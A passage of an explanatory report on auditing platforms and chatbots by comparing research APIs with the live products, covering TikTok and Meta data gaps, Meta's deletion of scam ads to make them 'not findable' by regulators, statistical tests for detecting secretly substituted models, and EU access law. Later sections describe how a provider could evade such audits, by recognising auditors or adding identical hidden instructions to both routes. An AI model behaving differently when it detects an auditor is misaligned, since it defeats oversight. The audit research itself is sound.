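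Losing deleted videos is still a serious problem for anyone studying an election. Between 33% and 42% of the missing videos, depending on the date of the check, had been played more than 100,000 times before they disappeared. By 4 March, 54% of the political videos were still online, compared with 79% of the others. For TikTok, the AI model was asked only about the party Alternative for Germany, so the figure for political videos may not apply to other parties.

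But TikTok's users could no longer see those videos either. To measure the difference between the API and the website, an auditor would have to check both on the same day and count only the videos that were still public.

Some content never reaches the APIs. TikTok's API can take 48 hours to include a new video, and Meta's library can take four days to include a new account, so a post that moderators remove quickly may never appear. Neither includes Stories, which normally disappear after a day, or live broadcasts. The study didn't use its sock-puppet accounts to record these formats, so it can't measure their share of what users view.

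### One Instagram post with 236 fields

An API may return a post but leave out some of its data. Bekavac and Mayer compared the data available for a single Instagram post. Instagram sent 236 fields to the browser, including identification numbers, counts and internal labels. The Content Library's API offered 100 fields, or 42%, and its web page for researchers offered 14.

Some of the missing fields could be very useful to an auditor. Meta doesn't document them, but Bekavac and Mayer guessed from their names that they record the result of a moderation review, whether Instagram discouraged people from sharing the post, and how it detected AI-generated material. Without these fields, a researcher might see that a post had stopped spreading but not whether Instagram had slowed it down.

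The study's highest figure for missing information is 83%, for TikTok. It comes from another team's July 2023 comparison, which found 186 fields on TikTok's website and 32 in the API. The figure is old and dates from the month TikTok opened the API to European researchers.

These percentages do not measure how much of what users see is missing. Instagram sends the browser some fields that are never displayed, and counting fields gives a trivial setting the same weight as a moderation decision. It would be more useful to list the fields an auditor needs for a particular question and check which of them the API provides.

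### How much can a researcher request?

Meta allows 1,000 searches in any seven days, and TikTok allows 1,000 requests a day. The sock-puppet accounts typically saw 200 to 300 posts in about an hour of browsing. An Instagram user who saw 250 posts a day would see 1,750 in a week, so a researcher who needed a separate search for each post could not look them all up.

Bekavac and Mayer conclude that researchers could follow only a small number of users on either platform. This seems too pessimistic for TikTok, because one request can cover 100 videos. If such large requests worked properly, TikTok's daily limit of 100,000 records would be enough for about 400 users.

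Comments use up the allowance faster. The most-commented post the accounts saw had about 3.2 million comments. Meta's limit is 500,000 comments a week, so collecting them all would take more than six weeks.

### One in eight TikTok videos

Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, checked whether videos missing from the API were also gone from TikTok. They queried the API for about 260,000 videos from records that users had donated, and it returned nothing for 70,239 of them. They then looked for those videos on TikTok's website and found that about 44,000 were still public.

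Part of this gap came from a technical fault. The researchers had requested videos in batches of 100, and when a batch contained a video that was no longer public, the API sometimes also left out public ones. They recovered about 12,000 videos by requesting new batches, then began requesting the others one at a time, which recovered only a few hundred more.

| What happened to the 70,239 videos | Share of them | Share of all 260,000 |
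|---|---|---|
| No longer public | 36% | 10% |
| Recovered by asking again | 18% | 5% |
| Public, but Canadian or an advertisement | 25% | 7% |
| Public, with no known reason for the gap | 21% | 6% |

The last two rows add up to about one in eight of the donated videos. The researchers stopped in May 2025, before they had retested every video individually. By then they had confirmed that 18,961 were missing, or about one in fourteen, but they had found so few of the others that the true share missing is probably close to one in eight.

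TikTok discloses in its documentation that its policy is to exclude Canadian videos from the API, although another page uses Canadian videos as an example. Excluding advertisements also appears to be a policy, but the researchers had to discover it themselves. The API also left out videos that TikTok had made, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a US bill that threatened to ban the app.

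That omission may not have been an attempt to protect the company, because the API also omitted some of Taylor Swift's videos and every tested video from the British newspaper The Sun, which TikTok had no obvious reason to hide. In a separate test of 339 creators whose videos TikTok was recommending in Germany, the API returned all ten tested videos for 69% of creators and none for five creators.

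The researchers sent TikTok examples and their report before publication. TikTok agreed to a meeting but had not publicly explained the gaps when the report came out. AI Forensics, the nonprofit where most of the researchers worked, first published the investigation on 2 June 2025 as a web page, *TikTok's Research API* (2025), with the subtitle "Broken by Design". Ten days later the subtitle was "Problems without Explanations", which fits the evidence better.

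### Wrong view counts during an election

An API can return the right videos with the wrong numbers. In *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*, Darius (2024) collected posts from about 400 political parties before the 2024 European elections. Some of TikTok's figures looked odd, so Darius and colleagues used a scraper to compare them with those on the website. The API's view and share counts were far too low, while its like count was nearly right. Its comment count was too high because it included the number of people who had saved the video.

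TikTok's staff promised a fix when the researchers contacted them, and by July 2024 a random sample of videos showed only tiny differences. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues date the apparent fix to September. *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025) also compared the API's engagement figures with those on TikTok's website and, according to Bekavac and Mayer, found that the API's were often much too low.

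A fault is the most likely explanation, because the errors ran in both directions. Darius suspects that the API was reading an outdated or incorrect database, and blames a lack of incentives to spend engineers' time on a free research service. Darius does not accuse TikTok of deception, though the company might have wanted political videos to look less popular than they were, and fixing the errors doesn't prove they were accidental.

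Even an unintentional fault in an API can ruin a study. Darius advised researchers who had used the API between March and July 2024 to collect their data again. Anyone who had used it to work out which parties reached the most people could have got the wrong answer without noticing. Reporting a fault didn't always help. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* reports that TikTok had not replied to bug reports filed in October.

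### YouTube's changing search results

YouTube's API gives inconsistent results for identical searches. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran the same searches every five days from 9 February to 30 April 2025. The searches covered six past topics, including the Brexit referendum and the 2014 World Cup, and were limited to videos uploaded within two weeks of a particular date. Since those dates were long past, the results should hardly have changed.

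By the end, as few as 30% of the distinct videos in the first and latest results combined appeared in both. At that level of overlap, each of two equally long lists would have only 46% of its videos in the other. Deletions could not explain the change, because old videos missing from earlier results also appeared. The API's limit on results could not explain it either, because the searches had not reached that limit.

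A researcher could easily miss this problem, because the number of results stayed fairly steady. The Brexit search, for example, always returned between 478 and 573 videos. Efstratiou suspects that YouTube shows a changing sample, weighted towards times when a topic was popular, but YouTube doesn't document this. Requests for specific videos by ID were much more reliable.

Efstratiou compared API results only with other API results, so the study can't show whether people who search on YouTube's website see a fuller list than the API returns. But an auditor comparing the API with the website would need to repeat the API search, as with a chatbot.

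### Do the cited cases show manipulation?

In their paper on the Two-Source Audit Model, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that fairwashing is "not theoretical" and give TikTok and Meta as examples, but the works they cite do not support this.

For TikTok, they cite Darius's article, which describes a fault that the company repaired. Later in the paper, they attribute the same election comparison to a European Commission announcement on a different subject, TikTok's advertising library. As Entrena-Serrano and colleagues summarise it, the Commission complained that the library lacked required information and was hard to search.

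The paper refers to inconsistencies in Meta's advertising and cites *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). That work covers Facebook's news feed and does not examine advertising or an API. It criticises an experiment from late 2020 in which some users saw posts in reverse chronological order and others kept the normal feed. The experiment found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 41% lower in the normal feed.

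During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the normal feed to limit false claims of election fraud, and the published study didn't mention them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time. Part of the normal feed's advantage may therefore have come from these emergency measures.

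But this doesn't show that Meta made the changes to mislead anyone, since the changes had another purpose. Bagchi and colleagues say only that companies "could conceivably" change their algorithms to look better in a study.

The TikTok evidence also contradicts the assumption by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues that any mismatch between a social media API and the website is intentional. The API failed to return about 14% of the donated videos that were still public, even after repeated requests. An auditor who treated a single missing video as proof of cheating would almost certainly accuse TikTok after checking a hundred videos, whatever the company's intentions. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor would have to measure how often the API fails to return videos that the company has no reason to hide.

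### What regulators could find in Meta's Ad Library

The strongest evidence of intent comes from internal documents rather than from a comparison of two sources. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) is a republished version of the investigation that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues recount. It quotes documents in which Meta's staff explain that they repeatedly searched the company's Ad Library for scams and deleted what they found so that such advertisements would be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

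The effort began in Japan, where Meta feared that the government would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 scam advertisements in one week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then compiled lists of search terms for other countries "to mimic what regulators may search for".

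Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading because the company had deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as the library. He argued that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and said users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone's point about deletion means that an ordinary two-source audit would probably have missed what Meta was doing. An auditor who checked whether ads on Facebook also appeared in the library would have found no discrepancy, because the deleted ads were missing from both.

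But scams can become rarer in the search results without becoming much rarer on the platforms. Suppose there are 10,000 scam advertisements, and the regulators' usual searches would find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the searches will find none, even though 90% of the scams remain. Regulators could detect this by randomly sampling the advertisements that real users see and measuring how many are scams. They could also keep changing their search terms, or keep them secret.

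Regulators can also act against scam advertisements without proving that a company hid them. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission announced that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been displayed billions of times in the EU. Under the Act, which regulates large online platforms, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess the risk properly or do enough to reduce it. In these findings, the Commission does not accuse Meta of manipulating its Ad Library.

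## When the two sources disagree, can the auditor say why?

An auditor can usually rule out some causes of a disagreement, but can seldom prove which of the others is responsible without records that only the provider holds. Deception is especially hard to prove because honest providers' routes may often disagree too. Wang and colleagues found a significant difference in 42 of their 63 comparisons. If none of those differences came from deception, 2% of providers deceive their auditors, and every deceiver produces a detectable gap, then finding a gap should raise the auditor's estimate of the probability of deception only from 2% to about 3%.

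### Six explanations and how to test them

To make progress, the auditor has to look for something that would happen under one explanation but not under the others.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gap shrinks towards zero as the auditor repeats the prompts | The gap exceeds within-source variation again on a fresh set of prompts |
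| Different or updated model snapshot | The gap opens on the date of an update to one route | The gap persists when the provider's records show the same snapshot on both routes |
| Ordinary deployment layers | Switching off search, memory or another feature narrows the gap | The gap persists when an inspector confirms that both routes have the same layers |
| Undisclosed routing or a technical fault | The gap comes and goes, or affects only some accounts, places or hours | Complete logs show that every request went to the intended model and servers |
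| Error in the auditor's set-up | The gap disappears when another team repeats the test with its own software | The method finds no gap between two batches from one route, but does find a difference planted on purpose |
| Deliberate deception | Known auditors get better answers than matched ordinary users, and internal documents show that this was the aim | Ordinary users get the same answers as the auditor, or the gap makes the company look worse |

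A disagreement between the two sources can have more than one cause. A company might update its chatbot in the same week that a fault sends some API requests to the wrong server, and the auditor would see only the combined effect.

It is hard to tell a new snapshot from a change in the deployment layers because outsiders can rarely see either. Wang and colleagues listed nine layers in which an API and a product could differ. They held five constant as far as they could, varied two (the system prompt and the model's settings), and could not observe the other two (the exact snapshot and the servers that run it). The variations they tried did not reproduce the products' behaviour, so they did not attribute the gap to any single cause.

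To test their own method, the auditor could add a sentence to the system prompt for half of the API requests, then check whether the usual cleaning and grading reveal a difference between the two halves. If they don't, the method would probably miss a real difference of that size too.

Even an auditor who identifies the layer responsible may not know whether anyone meant to mislead. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents that year in which users of the Grok chatbot on X got answers shaped by a modified system prompt. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. An outsider comparing Grok on X with Grok's API might have traced all three to the system prompt, but could not have determined whether each change was sabotage or a mistake.

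### Which model is the API serving?

Asking the model to identify itself does not help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that open models typically named only their family and developer. Questions about technical details such as size succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a short system prompt could often make a model name the wrong company.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared samples of text instead. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from an API and from a reference copy of the model, then counts the positions at which each pair of answers has the same word fragment. If the models are the same, an API answer should match a reference answer about as often as two answers from the same source match each other. The test measures:

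average match within the API + average match within the reference − 2 × average match between them

For a single yes-or-no answer, this equals 2(p − q)², where p and q are the two sources' probabilities of returning yes. That is twice the excess disagreement used earlier to compare an API with a chatbot. To learn how large the result could be by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sources and recalculates the result each time.

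In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. All 31 offered versions of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. Eleven of the endpoints differed from Meta's version. The researchers could not tell the cause of a difference from its size. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But its answers seemed less varied than the original's, and a change in sampling settings could also have that effect.

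*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor generates many answers with a reference copy of the model, scores them all, and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Ranks that cluster at one end indicate a difference, which could come from compression, further training, an added prompt or a complete replacement.

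Chauvin and colleagues (2025) detected very small changes to a model over time by repeatedly sending it the single letter "x" and averaging the log probabilities the API returned. These numbers show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word fragment. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the words it returns. At the lowest temperature, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two first words are almost equally likely, and both appear when the prompt is repeated. A tiny change in the model can make one of them stop appearing. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes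 in eight. Together AI's public changelog explained one of these changes, reporting that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Two other changes may have had a similar cause, and the paper gives no cause for the remaining five.

Honest providers run the same model in many ways, which can trigger false alarms. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to allow for this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. A harmless choice such as a different temperature tends to shift all the answers together, so their method first adjusts for that shift. If a provider secretly sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, some answers remain very surprising after the adjustment. The auditor raises the alarm if more answers remain very surprising than any of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups would normally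 produce.

The table gives each method's main reported result. AUC is the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, matching text | About 250 answers from the API and 250 from a reference copy | Median detection power of 77% against compressed or watermarked models |
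| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Log probabilities from two dates | AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for matching text |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied words | Short answers at the lowest temperature from two dates | AUC of 0.90 |
| Mei and colleagues, surprising answers | 200 API answers and the model's weights | With 10% of answers replaced, power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |

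Detection was much worse than these averages in some cases. Cai and colleagues found that the matching test had less than a 20% chance of detecting compressed versions of smaller models. Mei and colleagues' method almost never detected one older version of the advertised model in long answers, even when that version supplied a quarter of them.

### Why the tests cannot identify hidden layers

All these tests examine a system's output, and different combinations of model and layers can produce the same output. Suppose one model hedges on a question 30% of the time, and another hedges 10% of the time but has a hidden instruction that raises the rate to 30%. If their wording is otherwise the same, no test of their answers to that question can tell them apart.

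A provider's system prompt can also make the right model look like the wrong one. Mei and colleagues tested an endpoint whose provider openly added one. Their method flagged the endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long answers, although nothing suggested the provider had replaced the model. Among the 26 endpoints they classed as ordinary and honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%.

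None of the four methods in the table can show which model is behind ChatGPT's website. OpenAI does not publish the weights of its main models, and the website neither displays log probabilities nor lets users set the temperature. Using OpenAI's own API as the reference would only repeat the two-source audit with a more sensitive statistic, and might confirm a gap without explaining it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the API this way to check unofficial services that claimed to offer OpenAI's models, and found that one service's GPT-5 gave measurably different answers.

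### A fault that only the provider could explain

In August and early September 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problems to three overlapping faults. One began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this worse on 29 August, and 16% of requests went to the wrong servers during the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon sells access to Claude, the share peaked at 0.18%.

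At those peak rates, if an auditor had sent 200 requests directly to Anthropic and 200 through Bedrock, about 32 of the direct requests would have been misrouted and probably none of the Bedrock ones. The auditor might reasonably have suspected Anthropic of saving money by giving its direct customers a cheaper model. According to InfoQ (2025), the company denied ever lowering quality because of demand and said that each fault had caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates.

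Even with full access, Anthropic took time to find the causes. In *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log on its status page, the company announced on 12 September that it had identified them, more than five weeks after the misrouting began.

Outsiders have to take much of this account on trust, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation. But the dates and percentages are specific enough to check in part. An auditor who had sent the same prompts through both routes every day could look for a gap that grew after 29 August. The auditor would probably have missed the earlier phase, because only one or two of 200 daily requests would have been misdirected.

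### Can the Two-Source Audit Model work for chatbots?

The Two-Source Audit Model can work for chatbots only if the auditor knows how often an honest provider's API replies would differ from what users see, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues designed the model for yes-or-no decisions, so the auditor would also have to reduce each reply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether it told a patient to seek emergency care.

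An auditor who guesses applicants' sex from their names can check the accuracy of the guesses against census data, but no comparable reference data exist for honest chatbots. The measured gaps between API and product also vary too much to supply a standard figure. In Wang and colleagues' study, the gaps ranged from 3 points in the product's favour to 28 points in the API's. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT was less harmful than the API with GPT-4o but not with GPT-5, and that behaviour under one API name reversed within two months.

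An auditor can falsely accuse an honest provider even when the assumed disagreement rate is right on average, because the rate may vary from day to day. Suppose an auditor asks 200 yes-or-no questions through both the API and the user interface, and assumes that an honest provider's answers will differ 13% of the time, the rate Encarnación and colleagues measured for ChatGPT on questions about social bias. The auditor expects 26 disagreements and accuses the provider if there are 35 or more, which would happen to an honest provider about 4% of the time if the rate were always 13%. But if the rate is 8% on half of all days and 18% on the others, the average is still 13%, and the auditor will accuse an honest provider about 30% of the time.

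Using a provider's own measured gap as the honest rate is circular, since the provider may have been cheating when the auditor measured it. Mei and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because they classified endpoints as honest based partly on the providers' own statements.

An audit API that the company declares to be identical to its product would largely solve the problem. If the company is honest, the API's answers would differ from the product's only as often as the product's own answers differ between runs, which the auditor can measure by asking the product each question several times.

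Nobody expects a developer API to match the product exactly, so inspectors could verify the configuration of both routes and measure how much their answers differ. The auditor could then watch for increases. The inspectors would have to measure the difference separately for each kind of question and again after every significant update, so each measurement might not stay useful for long.

Auditors could also build their own chatbots around open models, with prompts, filters and memory that they control, and measure how much each chatbot's answers differ from the plain model's. This would give a plausible range of differences for honest products. But a threshold high enough to clear every honest product could also clear many dishonest ones. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the matching test and the rank-based test to allow for all their legitimate set-ups, neither test could detect a provider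 that replaced 10% of its answers.

### Why agreement is not proof

A company can alter the API and the user-facing product in the same way, for instance by adding the same hidden instruction to both. The two sources will then agree, as they would have when Meta deleted scam advertisements from both its platforms and its Ad Library.

A provider that recognises an auditor can also give it unusually good answers through both routes. Cai and colleagues list this as one way a dishonest provider could pass a test while giving other customers a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, which make recognition harder but not impossible.

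The auditor's accounts may not be among those affected. Only about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If a company tests a change on 10% of its accounts, an auditor with three accounts has a 73% chance of missing it, and would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one is affected. Wang and colleagues, who used three accounts each for Claude and Gemini and five for ChatGPT, acknowledge that they could not rule out hidden experiments of this kind.

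Agreement also applies only to the kinds of prompt the auditor tried. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing a matching test does not certify that a service is providing the right model. If 200 randomly chosen prompts produce no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If the prompts are all exam questions, they may never trigger a router that responds only to signs of acute distress.

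### Does a regulator need to know the cause?

Neumann and Singh argue that current audits miss what happens between the model and the product. An audit of the model can show whether it recognises distress, and an audit of the application can show what advice the user gets. Neither shows how memory, guidelines and filters changed the message. The people involved may not know either. In one of their examples, a doctor's question to a diagnostic tool passes through privacy filters and software that standardises medical terms before it reaches the model. The doctor may not know these steps exist, and each supplier may understand only its own step.

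Testing the layers one at a time may not be enough, because they can affect one another. For example, a system prompt alone might change 1% of answers and memory alone 2%, while the two together change 10%. Wang and colleagues' experiments could have missed such an effect because they never tested the system prompts and other settings in combination. Neumann and Singh give a good reason to look for these effects, but their examples are hypothetical, and they do not measure how common or large the effects are.

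A regulator may only need to know that users are affected, not why the sources disagree. If a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, a regulator with the right powers could order the company to fix it without knowing which filter failed. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) take a similar view. They deliberately do not separate the causes of a change, because any systematic change could disrupt an application or a study.

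This is a good reason to act before the cause is clear, but also a reason to skip the second source. A regulator who cares only about the effect on users can test the product and ignore the API. The comparison matters when somebody wants to rely on API results or suspects a company of hiding something, and then the cause matters too. If the company updated its chatbot last week, the auditor may only need to repeat the API test with the new model, but if it gave the auditor a specially prepared model, the auditor can no longer trust anything from that API.

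The cause also determines who has to fix the problem. If a hospital's own filter removed a warning from a chatbot's reply, retraining the model would not bring the warning back.

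## What access do laws and companies give auditors?

European law gives researchers and regulators several ways to get a second source, but most cover social media and search, and companies control how access works in practice. Neither of the EU's two main laws on the subject, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, expressly requires what an auditor tests to match the product people use. In the United States, access to a chatbot depends mainly on the company's consent.

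### Public data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers the data that is publicly accessible in their interfaces, in real time where technically possible. The researchers can work for nonprofits, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They may use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

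Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that no regulator has to approve these researchers first. Bekavac and Mayer still call them "vetted", perhaps because the platforms screen applicants themselves. Applicants have reported unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms have rejected projects for not focusing exclusively on systemic risks in the EU.

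The Act does not clearly define "publicly accessible" data, so each platform decides what to include in its research API. Bekavac and Mayer count everything a platform sends to the user's browser. By that definition, Meta's research API falls far short of what the Act requires, because it left out most of the fields that came with the Instagram post they examined. If only what appears on the screen counts, many of the missing fields would not be required.

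Contracts can also hinder a two-source audit. Some platforms forbid researchers to scrape, which removes the obvious second source for checking the API. Some also require researchers to submit drafts before publication, which gives a company time to fix a discrepancy quietly or press for changes. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge questions about whether their own sock-puppet accounts complied with the platforms' research terms.

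### What has the Commission enforced?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules against the largest services. The table shows its main decisions that bear on researchers' access.

| Date | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Preliminary findings that both made access too difficult and left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data |
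| 5 December 2025 | X | €120 million fine for three breaches, one of them about researchers' access |
| 15 July 2026 | X | Commission accepts X's action plan |
| 30 November 2026 | Meta | Commission accepts binding commitments on other parts of the October 2025 findings |

The decision against X matters most for two-source audits. Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the Commission objected to X's cumbersome application process and to terms that barred independent collection of public data, including by scraping. This suggests that a platform cannot meet its duty by offering an official route to data and banning every other one. Scraping lets researchers check the data they get through the official route, which they would otherwise have to trust.

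The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 90 working days to fix its breach of the rules on researchers' access to data. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and accepted the action plan 31 months later, according to its enforcement register. That is too slow for a researcher who needs data before an election. Accepting a plan doesn't prove that access has improved. Researchers can find that out only by applying for the data and checking it.

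The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* covers tools for reporting posts and challenging moderation decisions, but *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that the findings on researchers' access remain unresolved. TikTok settled a separate case about advertising transparency in December 2025, but the register, last updated on 6 November 2026, lists no final decision on researchers' access to TikTok. Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can still answer, so they do not establish that Meta or TikTok broke the law.

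### How researchers can request internal data

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see, such as a platform's records of which posts it recommended to whom. An auditor could use these records to see what the live system did, without scraping. The procedure became usable in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

*The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers request data from platforms in the EU. A researcher applies to the national regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. The application describes the research question, the risk and the planned work. Only the regulator in the headquarters country can make the formal request to the platform, and that request also specifies how the platform must provide the data. The platform then complies or asks for changes,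 and the two sides may go to mediation.

The platform can ask for changes only by claiming that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. An outsider may find either claim hard to check.

Goanta and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing what the company keeps. Their example is Romania's 2024 presidential election. The country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round after a little-known candidate surged with the help of a suspected manipulation campaign on TikTok. To work out what a researcher could ask for, the team combined TikTok's documentation, its research API and data donated by users.

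A second source can help before an audit begins by showing auditors what data to request. For example, Instagram sends browsers a field that appears to record a moderation review. An auditor who has seen this field can ask for it by name, and Meta would struggle to claim that it doesn't exist.

Goanta and colleagues also warn that applications could overwhelm the regulators in Ireland and the Netherlands. Of the 28 services on the Commission's register, Ireland is responsible for 17 and the Netherlands for six.

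### The Commission's own powers and the yearly audits

The Commission can demand information without applying for it, inspect a company's premises, require explanations of its algorithms and order access to its databases. In January 2025 it asked for access to X's APIs. An auditor with only API access cannot check what the API returns against a second source, but the Commission can also demand the records needed to do so.

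A company that gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. Breaking the Act's main duties can lead to a fine of up to 6%. The Commission can also use outsiders' work in these cases. It based its December 2026 findings about Meta's scam advertisements partly on external evidence that was already public.

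The Act also requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The audit firms used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure at a particular moment. These methods can confirm that a company has a policy but reveal much less about how a changing algorithm treats its users. The firms also applied the same legal requirements inconsistently.

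Solarova and colleagues cite an example from earlier research that shows what such an audit can miss. TikTok told test accounts that it had recommended 34% of their videos because "You commented on similar videos", but those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor would have missed the error without comparing TikTok's explanations with the accounts' history. Solarova and colleagues recommend more tests of this kind, with simulated users.

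Auditors are already free to run two-source audits. The European Commission's audit rules define a test as including "measurements, experiments or other checks", and auditors must justify the size and selection of their samples, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025). But the rules leave the choice of method largely to the audit firm, which the platform selects and pays. A firm that wants to keep its client has little incentive to look for a second source that might contradict the first.

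### ChatGPT comes under the Act

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. ChatGPT is the only standalone chatbot on the register of designated services, although the Commission opened an investigation of Grok in January 2026 through its case against X.

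The designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. It rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function each month, and many conversations don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not yet decided. This matters for the safety findings described earlier, because if only search is covered, a researcher might get data on which news sites ChatGPT cites but not on how it responds to someone with delusions.

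Citations would be a useful place to start. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI will have to consider how its choice of sources affects media pluralism, and the study of German-language news found that ChatGPT's website and API cited very different outlets. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

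Article 40(12) fits a chatbot less well. A public post already exists when a researcher asks for it, but ChatGPT writes most of its answers in private conversations. A right to publicly accessible data does not clearly include a right to send thousands of prompts and record the replies. Unless the Commission interprets Article 40(12) to include this right, researchers may need Article 40(4) to obtain logs of real answers, with strong protection for the users.

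### What the AI Act lets the Commission test

The AI Act regulates the models behind such products. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, if the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

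Under the timetable in the Act, this power has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act.

Article 92 does not require the API to behave like the product. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when a company adds other parts, such as a user interface. OpenAI could therefore give the Commission genuine access to a GPT model without the system prompt, memory, router and filters that shape ChatGPT's answers. The Commission would learn about the model but could be wrong about what users experience.

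When one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the EU AI Act gives the AI Office powers to supervise the system as well as the model. The Commission could also ask the company to list in writing every difference between the access route used for testing and the product. Misleading answers to formal requests for information can lead to fines under the Act, so the company would have a reason to be accurate.

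The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring that tests match what users see. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate systemic risks in conditions that match how they expect people to use the model, including its tools. That would rule out testing a model without web search if its main product searches by default. But the commitment covers only severe risks and leaves much of the judgment to the company.

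The Digital Services Act's duties apply to the service that people use, so an audit of TikTok's recommendations that looked only at a special test version would not examine what the law covers. But the Act does not limit how much a research API may differ from the website, or specify how to measure the difference.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US government has no general power to make a company open its chatbot to auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models through agreements with their developers. In January 2026 it released draft guidelines on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The guidelines can improve how evaluators run and report tests, but they are voluntary and don't require companies to give evaluators access to their products.

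Encarnación and colleagues cite the draft as a sign that benchmarks are becoming part of how governments oversee AI. They argue that safety evaluations should therefore take account of the access route, web search and variation between runs. Stating the access route would take little effort, since evaluators already know which one they used. It is especially important because guidelines for automated testing tend to favour APIs for practical reasons.

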